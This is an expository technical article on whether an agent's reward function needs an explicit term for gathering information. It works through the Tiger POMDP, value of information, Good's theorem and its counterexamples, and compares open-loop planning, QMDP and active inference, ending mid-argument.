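# Whether a reward function needs an explicit term for seeking information

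## Acting on incomplete information

A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent might take in each situation, and the agent's goal is to choose actions that maximize its total reward. Researchers in artificial intelligence, operations research and cognitive science use reward functions to specify what a robot or program should achieve, or to model what an animal seeks. Usually the agent cannot see everything relevant to its choice, so it may need to gather information first, as when a doctor orders a test before prescribing or a lost robot looks for a landmark. These actions don't advance the task by themselves. A designer therefore has to decide whether the reward function should include a separate reward for gaining information, called an *epistemic term*, or whether rewarding the task alone will lead a capable agent to find out what it needs.

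Specialists disagree about whether a reward function needs an explicit term for seeking information, or at least they build different systems. In active inference, a framework with roots in neuroscience, the quantity that an agent minimizes includes such a term. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, points out that the best possible policy for an ordinary reward already balances gathering information against collecting reward, even though reinforcement learning seems to lack a term for information. One small puzzle illustrates nearly all the vocabulary needed to compare these positions.

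### The Tiger problem

An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The tiger is initially equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open either door or listen. Opening the prize's door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. When the agent listens, the sound comes from the tiger's true side 85% of the time.

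*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) adapted the puzzle from an older one, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gave it the numbers above. In both papers, the game continues after a door opens, with the tiger in a new random place. Here, opening a door ends the episode, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) also uses this version. The puzzle is tiny, but it cleanly separates the action that informs from the actions that score, which is probably why people still test new methods on it.

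### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model of a decision problem without hidden facts is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

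In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent can't observe the state directly. Instead it receives observations, and the function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Tiger has two states (tiger left, tiger right) and two observations, which are sounds. Listening doesn't move the tiger. The reward still depends on states and actions, not on what the agent knows. In this report, "task reward" means a reward of this kind, which covers only the things the designer cares about and adds nothing for knowledge.

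An agent that reacted only to its latest observation would have to treat the first growl and the fifth alike. It needs memory, and a *belief* is the useful thing to remember. A belief gives a probability for each possible state, based on everything the agent has done and observed. A single best guess would leave out the agent's uncertainty. In Kaelbling and colleagues' example, a robot in an office building is almost sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it acted as though it were on the likelier floor, it would ignore the fact that it might be on the other. Once the agent has computed its full belief correctly, further details of its history add no information about the present state.

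Bayes' rule moves the belief from one step to the next. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new probability of state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a,b)},$$

where the denominator is the overall probability of that observation and makes the new beliefs sum to 1. Suppose the agent in Tiger starts at 0.5 and hears the tiger on the left. The new belief in "left" is

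$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85.$$

A second sound from the left raises the belief from 0.85 to $0.7225/(0.7225+0.0225)$, or about 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right, the two would have cancelled out, returning the belief to 0.5.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every belief. "Listen until one side reaches 0.95, then open the other door" is a policy for Tiger, and so is "open the left door at once". Comparing policies requires specifying how far ahead rewards count. With a finite *horizon*, the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed number of steps. With *discounting*, it multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the task need not end. Kaelbling and colleagues note that discounting amounts to playing a game that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. Wei treats $1/(1-\gamma)$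 as a rough planning horizon, which is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The choice of horizon or discount matters more here than in most problems because an agent gives up reward now for information it uses later.

The *Bayes-optimal* policy maximizes expected task reward given the agent's starting beliefs, taking into account how future observations will change the agent's later choices.

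### From hidden states to visible beliefs

The agent cannot see the state, but it can see its own belief. That allows a trick on which much of the later argument depends: treat the belief itself as the state. The result is an ordinary, fully observable decision process, the *belief MDP*. Its reward is the task reward averaged over the belief,

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a),$$

and its best achievable value satisfies

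$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[\rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,V(b'_{a,o})\Big],$$

with $b'_{a,o}$ for the belief after doing $a$ and observing $o$. In words: the value of a belief is the reward expected now plus the average value of the beliefs that may follow, if the agent picks its best action.

In Tiger one number describes the whole belief, so the belief MDP is easy to picture. Write $b$ for the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door then has expected reward $10b - 100(1-b) = 110b - 100$, which is −45 when the agent knows nothing. Listening at $b = 0.5$ leads to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal chances. Listening at 0.85 leads to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. (The average of those two outcomes is again 0.85. An agent with a correct model can expect a sound to move its belief, but it cannot expect in advance to be moved to one side.)

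$\rho$ seems to reward the agent for merely believing that things are good. Cassandra and colleagues raise this worry and answer that the agent cannot deliberately delude itself, because Bayes' rule determines its belief. That answer holds only if the agent's model of transitions and observations is correct. Suppose the agent takes its hearing to be 99% reliable when it is actually 85% reliable. After one sound from the left, it would assign a probability of 0.99 to the tiger being there and value opening the right door at +8.9, but the true value is −6.5.

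The construction does not separate information-gathering actions from other actions. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this an advantage, because most actions both change the world and provide information. A robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and one that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

The exact solution is hard to compute. Even with a handful of states there are infinitely many beliefs, and finding the best policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe means that no efficient algorithm exists. In large problems, even computing the belief is infeasible. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark in which language models search a document for passages they cannot see, the hidden state is the subset of passages the model has found so far. There are too many subsets to assign each a probability, so the model instead estimates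 how complete its information is. Practical agents therefore use approximations, which may not lead them to gather information even if the exact solution would.

### Measuring information

*Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\ln b(s).$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when the agent is certain, and for two states it peaks at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, when both are equally likely. The numbers for Tiger are as follows.

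| Sounds heard so far | Belief in "left" | Entropy (nats) | Expected reward for opening the right door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.5 | 0.693 | −45 |
| one left | 0.85 | 0.423 | −6.5 |
| two left | 0.970 | 0.135 | +6.7 |
| three left | 0.995 | 0.034 | +9.4 |
| one left, one right | 0.5 | 0.693 | −45 |

The *information gain* of an action is the entropy now minus the entropy the agent expects after the observation. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, credit the measure to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on experiments. The first act of listening gains $0.693 - 0.423 = 0.270$ nats, whichever side the sound comes from. For the second, which starts from 0.85, the expected entropy afterwards is $0.745 \times 0.135 + 0.255 \times 0.693 \approx 0.278$, so the gain is about 0.145 nats. A contradictory second sound would raise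 the entropy from 0.423 to 0.693, but information gain is an average over what the agent might hear, and it never falls below zero.

The table's last two columns measure different things. Changing the penalty for meeting the tiger from −100 to −1 changes every expected reward but none of the entropies. The blog post *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* recounts that Ronald Howard, an operations researcher, criticized information theory on these grounds in 1966, because two equally random processes can cause a decision-maker vastly different losses. He proposed measuring information by the reward a decision-maker would give up to have it. This quantity, the *value of information*, is the increase in expected task reward from being able to act on an observation. Listening in Tiger is worthwhile when this value exceeds the penalty for listening.

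### Not knowing how the world works

So far the agent has known the rules and lacked only a fact about the present, but often it doesn't know the rules either. The same post distinguishes *noisy perception* from an *unknown context*. In noisy perception, a poor sensor, such as a bad camera, blurs the current state. In an unknown context, the agent can see where it is but doesn't know some fixed fact that determines what its actions will lead to, such as which corner of a maze holds the goal.

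The mathematics can treat an unknown rule as one more hidden part of the state. Suppose the agent in Tiger does not know whether its hearing is 85% reliable or useless (right half the time), and gives each possibility probability one half. There are now four states, and Bayes' rule applies as before: tiger left or right, with hearing good or useless. After one sound from the left, the agent's belief in "left" is 0.675, but its belief in good hearing has not changed because there is no second sound to compare with the first. After two sounds from the left, it puts 0.78 on "left", well below the earlier 0.97, and 0.60 on good hearing. If the two sounds disagree, its belief in good hearing drops to 0.34. The agent has learned about its hearing while listening for the tiger, and the rewards for doors and for listening have not changed.

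*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes the general step of turning uncertainty about the dynamics into uncertainty about the current state of an enlarged problem, usually called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. If the physical state is also hidden, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines that state and the agent's running statistics about the unknown transition and observation rules into one "hyper-state". The reward still depends only on the physical state and the action. So an argument about POMDPs in general also covers agents that must learn how their world works, provided that they begin with a probability for each way it might work. In practice, however, the enlarged problem is intractable to solve exactly, even in the fully observable case (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), and many results, including Cooper and Velasquez's, assume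 a known model from the start.

### What the claim can mean

"The reward must encode information-seeking" is ambiguous, and people who argue over it are sometimes defending different statements.

An explicit reward for information can mean that the designer values knowledge for its own sake. For example, someone who sends a robot to map a cave wants the map itself, which amounts to a low-entropy belief about the cave. Some extensions of the POMDP handle such tasks by defining reward directly on beliefs. *SeekerGym* is similar in that its reward is the share of the relevant passages that the model has retrieved by the end.

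It can also mean that the reward *given to the agent* should contain an epistemic term even though the designer cares only about the task. In Tiger, one might add the information gain in nats to the task reward, so that the first act of listening scores −0.73 instead of −1. Cooper and Velasquez study this sum. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) proposes a related objective, with a weight on information gain and a further term for risk, and defends the information term on safety grounds, arguing that what the agent learns now prevents violations later. Knowledge is a means here, and adding the term amounts to claiming that the agent needs it to get good results.

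The planning or training method can also make an agent explore, without any change to the reward function. Wei describes planners that choose actions to reduce entropy while the belief is uncertain, then switch to choosing actions for reward. In Tiger, such a planner would listen until the entropy of its belief fell below a threshold set in the planner, then open a door. The rewards would still be −1, +10 and −100. In posterior sampling, the agent starts each episode by drawing one model of the world at random, according to the models' current probabilities, and acts as if that model were true. It explores because it acts on different models in different episodes. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) tests this method on a version of Tiger with an unknown parameter.

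The dispute is mostly about a designer who wants the task done and wonders what to put in the agent's reward. Let $R$ be the task reward and $\phi$ an epistemic term. Let $M$ be the method that turns a reward function into a policy, whether an exact planner, an approximate one or a training run, and let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected total of $R$, and of nothing else, that policy $\pi$ collects. Keeping $M$ explicit matters, because what an objective favours and what a learning process finds can come apart; Viteri and colleagues study exact maximizers for that reason. The question is then for which methods and which problems there is a $\phi$ such that

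$$J_R\big(M(R+\phi)\big) > J_R\big(M(R)\big).$$

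## How expected reward already pays for information

Suppose $M$ is an exact planner, meaning that it finds the Bayes-optimal policy for any reward function it receives, and suppose its model of the world is correct. Then $M(R)$ has the highest possible $J_R$ by definition. The $J_R$ of $M(R+\phi)$ can at best equal this, so no epistemic term $\phi$ satisfies the inequality. Such a planner already listens the right number of times in Tiger, so an extra reward for listening either leaves its behavior unchanged or makes it worse.

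This argument is valid, but it explains little, because it would hold even if information were useless. It doesn't show how a reward function with no term for knowledge creates a motive to find things out, or how strong that motive is. To explain both, we have to calculate how much an observation adds to expected reward.

### The price of an observation

Howard's measure starts from an agent that must choose a single act on the belief $b$. Without further information, the best it can expect is $\max_a \sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. Now let a clairvoyant name the true state before the agent chooses. The agent can then pick the best act for each state, and the value of perfect information is the difference:

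$$\text{VPI} = \sum_s b(s)\max_a R(s,a)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s b(s)R(s,a).$$

Most observations are not clairvoyant. They are clues, like the sounds in Tiger. Raiffa and Schlaifer extended the idea in 1961 to the value of imperfect information, which Wei adapts to POMDPs. If $b_o$ is the belief after observation $o$, then

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_o P(o)\max_a \sum_s b_o(s)R(s,a)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s b(s)R(s,a).$$

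Both formulas take the reward the agent can expect if it chooses after getting the information and subtract the reward it can expect if it chooses before, without adding any reward for having the information itself.

Suppose the agent in Tiger has to open a door right now. Either door is worth −45. A clairvoyant would raise that to 10, so perfect information is worth 55. A single sound would raise it to −6.5, so the sound is worth 38.5, and its price is 1. (The sound removes 39% of the entropy but supplies 70% of the value of certainty.)

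An observation has value only if it might change what the agent does. If the agent in Tiger can also walk away for a reward of 0, one sound is worth nothing, because opening the better door afterwards still has an expected reward of −6.5 and the agent would walk away whatever it heard. The sound still provides 0.270 nats of information. Two sounds together are worth about 5.0, since they agree with probability 0.745 and opening the better door then has an expected reward of 6.7. The value of several observations can therefore differ from the sum of their individual values, and an agent that evaluates them one at a time can miss a good plan.

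### Why free information cannot lower expected reward

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never has negative value. According to Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, Good's note started from a question by the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should bother to make new observations.

The proof takes three steps. Let $a^*$ be the best act for an agent that doesn't look. After any observation $o$, the agent picks the act that is best given $o$, and this act is at least as good, given $o$, as $a^*$. Averaging over the observations gives

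$$\sum_o P(o)\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)\mid o]\;\ge\;\sum_o P(o)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s,a^*)\mid o]\;=\;\mathbb{E}[R(s,a^*)].$$

The right-hand side is the reward the agent could expect without looking. An agent that looks can always ignore what it saw and do $a^*$, so looking cannot lower its expected reward. The inequality is strict if some observation with positive probability makes another act strictly better than $a^*$. A particular observation can still mislead the agent, because the guarantee is about the average, computed with the agent's beliefs from before it looked.

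Good had several forerunners. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version of his result in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to evidence that makes a proposition more likely without making it certain, such as a glance in poor light.

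Ramsey's version rests on a graph that is useful for POMDPs. For the tiger problem, the graph shows expected reward against the belief $b$ that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door gives the rising line $110b-100$, and opening the left door gives the falling line $10-110b$. The agent chooses the door with the higher expected reward, so the value of its belief is V-shaped, with a minimum of −45 at $b=0.5$. A sound moves the belief from there to 0.15 or 0.85, and the value is −6.5 at both points. A straight line between those points passes 38.5 above the bottom of the V, and that height is the value of the sound.

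The same holds for plans of many steps. If a fixed plan specifies what to do after each sequence of observations, its expected reward is linear in the starting belief, because the belief only supplies the weights for an average over states. The optimal value is the maximum of many such linear functions, so it is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line between two of its points. When an observation leaves the state unchanged, the present belief is the average of the beliefs that may follow. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of those later beliefs is then at least the value of the present one. A belief with zero entropy can still have low value, for example when a robot is certain that its battery is flat.

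In the Bellman equation for the belief MDP, the sum over observations is outside $V(b'_{a,o})$, and $V$ contains the maximum over later actions. The equation therefore already averages over maxima, as the formula for VOI does. Wei proves that, for every belief and action, the resulting value is at least as high as the value for an agent that plans as if it will never receive an observation.

*On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* isolates this effect in a small experiment. It places an agent on a 3×3 grid, between two squares that might be the goal. The correct square gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −10. Only a square on the far side of the grid reveals which is which, and reaching it gives no reward. An approximately optimal planner, rewarded only for the task, moved away from both candidates to the revealing square and then went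 back to the goal. Its two best first moves would have been tied if it could make no further observations, so only the value of future observations can have decided between them. On another grid, where every move gave the agent about the same amount of information about its position, it headed straight for the goal.

### How long to listen for the tiger

Tiger is small enough to solve completely from the task reward, here without discounting. Because opposite sounds cancel, the belief depends only on the lead, the number of sounds from one side minus the number from the other. Consider the policy "listen until one side leads by $k$, then open the other door". The odds of being right are $(0.85/0.15)^k$ to 1, so the probability of finding the prize is

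$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+(0.15/0.85)^k}.$$

Each sound moves the lead toward the true side by $0.85-0.15=0.7$ on average. The final lead toward the true side averages $k(2p_k-1)$, so the agent needs $N_k = k(2p_k-1)/0.7$ sounds on average. Its expected total reward is $110p_k - 100 - N_k$.

| Lead required before opening | Probability of the prize | Average number of sounds | Expected total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
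| 0 (open at once) | 0.5 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.68 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.24 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.70 | 4.2 |

Waiting for a lead of three is the best of all policies, not just those of this form. Once one side leads by three, opening is worth 9.4. Listening again reduces the reward by 1 and the prize is 10, so no plan that starts with more listening can be worth more than 9. At a lead of two, opening is worth 6.7, while listening until the lead reaches three is worth 7.8. At smaller leads, the advantage of listening is even larger.

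The task reward determines both that the agent should listen and when it should stop. The best stopping point depends on the stakes. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 1 instead of 100, the best policy would be to open a door after a single sound, for an expected total reward of 7.35. Waiting until one side led by two sounds would reduce the total to 6.98.

### Which variables are worth observing

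Before working out numbers for a larger problem, one may want to know which variables the agent has any reason to observe. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives a test that needs only a diagram of which variables influence which others. The diagram has a node for each variable, including one for the decision $D$ and one or more for utility, which represents reward here. An arrow into $D$ means that the agent sees that variable before choosing. A variable $X$ has value of information if adding an arrow from $X$ to $D$ raises the highest expected utility the agent can reach.

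One of their examples is a university's program for predicting applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The program's utility depends on its prediction and the true grade. Race influences which high school an applicant attended, the school influences the quality of the education, and education influences the grade. High school can be worth observing because it affects utility through education and the grade, but gender can't be, because it influences only the program's input.

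The general test uses *d-separation*, a rule for reading off which variables can carry information about one another. A path between two variables is blocked if it runs through a variable that the agent already observes. (Common effects work the other way: a path through one is blocked unless the agent observes it or something it influences.) An observation $X$ is useless if

$$X \perp U^D \mid \big(\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}\big)\setminus\{X\},$$

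where $U^D$ stands for the utilities that the decision can affect and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ for everything the agent observes. In words, the decision and the other observations together block every path from $X$ to utility. Race fails to be useful in the example because the observed high school blocks its path to the grade. Take high school away from the program, and the path reopens: race becomes a variable the program could profit from seeing. In Tiger, a sound is connected to the reward through the tiger's position, and it would become useless if the agent could see the tiger.

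Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the diagram alone can do better. Any variable the test rules out has no value of information under any probabilities and rewards that fit the diagram, and any variable it doesn't rule out has value under some of them. The specific probabilities and rewards determine how much value the variable has and whether that exceeds the reward given up to observe it. The theorem covers only a single decision and only variables that the decision doesn't influence, so applying it to a long task requires fixing the later choices first.

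### Exceptions to Good's theorem

Philosophers have found several counterexamples to the principle that an agent should gather information before acting if the information is free. In many of them, an agent with an accurate model should decline the information, and a bonus for information would encourage it to seek it anyway.

Getting information can spoil the thing the information is about. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but would lose that enjoyment by learning who the villain is. A commenter on his post replied that reading a novel with a known ending is a different act from reading it in suspense. That redescription saves the theorem but makes it inapplicable, since Good compares the same acts before and after looking. Skyrms gives a simpler example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello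 makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it. A POMDP can model the match easily, because the transition function records that testing the match uses it up. To model the novel, the state has to include what the reader knows.

Other people's reactions can also make gathering information a disadvantage. Nobody will bet against a card player they have seen peeking at the deck. Schwarz describes a stranger case with a reliable predictor. If the predictor expected the agent to look out of the window, she put \$1 in a black box, and otherwise she put \$2 in a white one. The agent thinks the two equally likely. Without looking, it takes the white box, with an expected payoff of \$1. If it looks, it concludes that she foresaw this and takes the black box, which it had earlier valued at only 50 cents. The agent uses causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it brings about. Skyrms had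 argued that Good's theorem holds in this theory under suitable conditions but fails in the rival evidential theory, which evaluates an act partly as a sign of how things already are. Schwarz finds that repair unconvincing. Ordinary POMDPs avoid the dispute by assuming that the starting state doesn't depend on which policy the agent will follow, an assumption that fails when there is a good predictor.

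In Ahmed and Salow's main example, the agent can't tell exactly what it has learned. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance narrows the position to the true one and its two neighbors. The agent is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying \$1 if the position is odd and the other if it is even. Before looking, it should buy neither, because each is worth 50 cents. If it glances when the hand is at 53, positions 52, 53 and 54 remain. Two of them are even, so the bet on even now seems worth 67 cents, and the agent buys it and loses. It would lose in the same way at every other position, so an agent that foresees this should refuse to look.

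One objection is that an agent can always tell what its evidence is, and could therefore work out that the hand was at the middle position. Ahmed and Salow answer that this is a contested claim about perception, and a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on it. A second objection is that a glance would leave the agent most confident in the true position. This removes the problem if the confidence is high enough, but they show that at suitable prices the problem returns whenever each neighboring position keeps a probability above one quarter. The objection about evidence seems stronger for an artificial agent than for people, since a program normally has access to its exact sensor reading. The POMDP formalism assumes this access, because Bayes' rule conditions on the observation $o$ itself.

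Agents that don't maximize expected utility can also prefer ignorance. Suppose a number is drawn at random from 1 to 100. Many people would rather have a bet that pays \$5 million on 2 to 11 than one that pays \$1 million on 1 to 11. But if both bets also pay \$1 million on 12 to 100, they switch to the second, which now pays \$1 million for certain. Now suppose they can learn for free, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, the two choices are identical, so in one of them they may abandon the bet they preferred at first. Critics argue that these preferences are irrational because people who hold them would pay to avoid information. Defenders answer that it is reasonable to be averse to risk across outcomes, and that learning only a little is itself risky. Maximizing expected total reward rules out these preferences by construction.

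A related failure appears when an agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't hold for such agents under the plausible decision rules available. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that such agents can sometimes do better by ignoring even relevant information.

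Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that avoids their own counterexamples: a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The proof requires little more than a consistent ranking of acts, because doing the same thing whatever the answer is counts as one way of depending on it. A POMDP planner does something close to this when it searches over all policies, including those that ignore every observation. The planner can also reject an observation if getting it would lose more reward than it would gain. The argument for a task-only reward therefore depends on the agent weighing information correctly, not on information being good in every case.

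### What the argument assumes

Weighing information correctly is a demanding requirement, and each part of it does identifiable work in the proof.

The agent's model has to be accurate enough, because the proof uses the same probabilities for the reward the agent expects and the reward it gets. The overconfident agent from earlier, whose model puts its hearing at 99% reliable, stops listening at a lead of two. It expects about 7.9 but averages 4.0, which is 1.2 below the best policy. If its model instead treats its hearing as useless, it opens a door at once and averages −45. This second mistake, which undervalues information, loses about forty times as much reward as the first.

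The prior must give some probability to the possibilities that matter, because it determines $P(o)$ and the beliefs after each observation, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. A small probability can be enough. In Tiger, an agent that assigns a 3% probability to its hearing being 85% reliable, and the rest to its hearing being useless, will still expect listening for the first time to be worth the reward it gives up.

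Expected reward gives an agent a reason to seek information only if it plans far enough ahead to include the choice that the information improves. In the version of Tiger that allows walking away, an agent that looks only one sound ahead leaves with 0, one that looks two sounds ahead expects about 3.0, and one with no limit expects 5.2. Discounting also weakens the incentive to listen, because it shrinks the later gain but not the immediate penalty for listening.

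The task reward has to capture what the designer wants. $R$ appears on both sides of Good's inequality, so the proof shows that information helps the agent maximize $R$, whatever $R$ is. If the designer wants a map of the cave but $R$ rewards only reaching the exit, the agent will learn only as much about the cave as helps it get out.

Finally, the agent must plan through its own future beliefs, which puts the maximum inside the sum over observations. It must also trust those beliefs. Skyrms makes this condition precise by requiring that, if the agent supposes it will later assign a proposition probability $x$, it must assign the proposition probability $x$ now under that supposition. Ulysses failed this condition when he expected the sirens to convince him that the rocks were harmless, and he was right to have himself tied up. A planner can also fail to account for its future beliefs by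 choosing its whole sequence of actions as though it would learn nothing along the way. The maximum then moves outside the sum, and the two sides of the inequality become equal, so listening appears to be worth nothing.

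## Planners that ignore what they will learn

An open-loop planner fixes all its actions in advance, so it assigns no value to listening for the tiger, even if its reward function and model of the world are correct. The fault lies in the planning method $M$. To avoid the computation that exact planning requires, designers simplify how the agent treats its future observations, and these simplifications can underestimate or overestimate what it will learn. Open-loop planning assumes that the agent will learn nothing, while QMDP assumes that it will know the true state after one more step.

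### Learning nothing

Wei writes the value function of an open-loop planner as a variant of the Bellman equation for the belief MDP:

$$V^{\text{open}}(b) = \max_a \Big[\rho(b,a) + \gamma\, V^{\text{open}}(\bar b_a)\Big], \qquad \bar b_a(s') = \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

The belief $\bar b_a$ accounts for the action's effect on the world but not for anything the agent may observe afterwards, and it is the average of the beliefs the agent could hold after observing. A Bayes-optimal planner evaluates each of those beliefs and then averages the values, whereas an open-loop planner evaluates only the average belief. On Ramsey's graph, the open-loop planner uses the value at the bottom of the V, even though a sound would move the agent's belief to one of the two higher points.

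In undiscounted Tiger, a plan to listen $n$ times and then open a door is therefore worth $-45-n$. The best choice of $n$ is zero, so the planner opens a door at once and averages −45, while the best policy averages 5.2. If the planner could walk away for a reward of 0, it would do that and forgo the 5.2.

In practice, an open-loop planner usually takes the first action of its plan, updates its belief from what it observes, and plans again. This helps when informative observations arrive whatever the agent does, but it gives the agent no reason to seek them. In Tiger, the agent never hears a sound because its first action ends the episode.

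Discounting can hide the error. With $\gamma = 0.95$, listening once and then opening a door is worth $-1 + 0.95 \times (-45) = -43.75$, which is better than the −45 for opening one immediately, and listening forever is worth −20. The open-loop planner now listens, but only to put off a loss, and it opens a door as soon as one sound moves its belief to 0.85. Whether an agent listens is therefore a poor test of whether it values information.

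People plan this way because it takes less computation. Over three steps, Tiger's three actions allow 27 fixed sequences, but 2,187 plans that specify a response to each possible sound. Wei describes a compromise by Flaspohler and colleagues, who plan open-loop where the value of information is low and closed-loop elsewhere.

### Knowing everything one step from now

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling described QMDP in 1995. It first solves the problem as if the agent could see the state, which gives a value $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ for each action in each state. It then averages these values over the belief:

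$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a).$$

The averaging accounts for the agent's current uncertainty, but everything after the next action comes from the solution for an agent that sees the state. The method therefore overestimates what the agent will be able to do.

An agent that could see the tiger would get 10 by opening the right door now, or 9 by listening first, so QMDP values listening at 9 for every belief. It opens a door once $110b - 100$ exceeds 9, which happens when it has heard three more sounds from one side than the other. The Bayes-optimal policy is the same.

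QMDP chooses listening by accident. It values actions as if the agent will know where the tiger is after the next step, whatever the agent does, and listening is the only action that lets a step pass without opening a door. Suppose the agent can also wait, which gives a reward of −0.5 and no information. QMDP values waiting at 9.5 and listening at 9, so the agent waits. Its belief hasn't changed, so it makes the same calculation at every step and waits forever, each time assuming it will know where the tiger is on the next step.

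Wei writes that QMDP agents don't take information-gathering actions. Tiger shows that they sometimes do, though never for the sake of the information. It also gives a method $M$ for which an extra reward $\phi$ raises the task reward. With an extra reward of 0.6 for each listen, the waiting agent values listening at 9.6. It then listens until one side leads by four, for an expected task reward of 4.2. The original rewards were not at fault, since a planner that accounted for its own uncertainty would have expected 5.2 with them.

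### Expected free energy

Active inference grew out of the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Agents in this framework have preferences over observations, expressed as a probability distribution $\tilde P(o)$ in which the observations they want are the likely ones. They choose the sequence of actions $\mathbf a$ with the lowest *expected free energy*, whose commonest form is

$$G(\mathbf a) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid \mathbf a)}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid \mathbf a)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s\mid o,\mathbf a)\,\|\,Q(s\mid \mathbf a)\big)\Big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}.$$

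$Q$ stands for the agent's predictions. The pragmatic value is high if the agent expects to observe what it prefers. If a designer sets $\tilde P(o)$ proportional to $\exp(R(o))$, then $\log \tilde P(o)$ equals the reward $R(o)$ plus a constant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution is from another, here the belief after an observation from the belief before it. Its average is the information gain. Because both terms have minus signs, an agent with low expected free energy gets both what it prefers and information.

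*Information gathering in POMDPs using active inference* (Walraven, Sijs and Burghouts, 2025) splits the same quantity differently. The agent seeks varied observations, favors the ones it wants, and avoids states where observations are noisy. The two versions agree because information gain equals the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part due to noise.

Walraven and colleagues also point out that a "policy" in active inference is commonly a fixed sequence of actions, and that planners typically list and score every sequence. (Their own method uses a tree search instead, because the list soon becomes too long.) So the standard scheme combines an epistemic term with open-loop planning. It scores a sequence higher if its observations would be informative, but does not calculate how the agent would use that information to choose later actions.

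Whether the dynamics are open-loop depends on how the designer writes $Q$. The standard scheme predicts the states at each time step separately. In an appendix, Wei predicts them jointly, as whole paths through time, and arrives at the recursion of QMDP, which makes the opposite error to open-loop planning.

### What the epistemic term makes up for

Reinforcement learning and active inference usually describe their agents in different terms, which makes them hard to compare. Wei removes the difficulty by writing expected free energy as a belief MDP with reward

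$$R^{\text{EFE}}(b,a) = \rho(b,a) + IG(b,a),$$

where $IG$ is the information gain, and with the open-loop belief $\bar b_a$ as the next state. Because $\bar b_a$ follows with certainty from $b$ and $a$, a best sequence of actions and a best policy on these predicted beliefs achieve the same expected free energy. Now three policies are comparable: the Bayes-optimal one, the open-loop one, and the one that minimizes expected free energy. The last two plan with the same dynamics and differ only in the epistemic term. Wei lets all three update their beliefs as they act.

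Wei's next step bounds what an open-loop planner overlooks. Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward. If an observation arrives, the average open-loop value of the beliefs that may follow exceeds the value of their average by at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\,IG(b,a)}.$$

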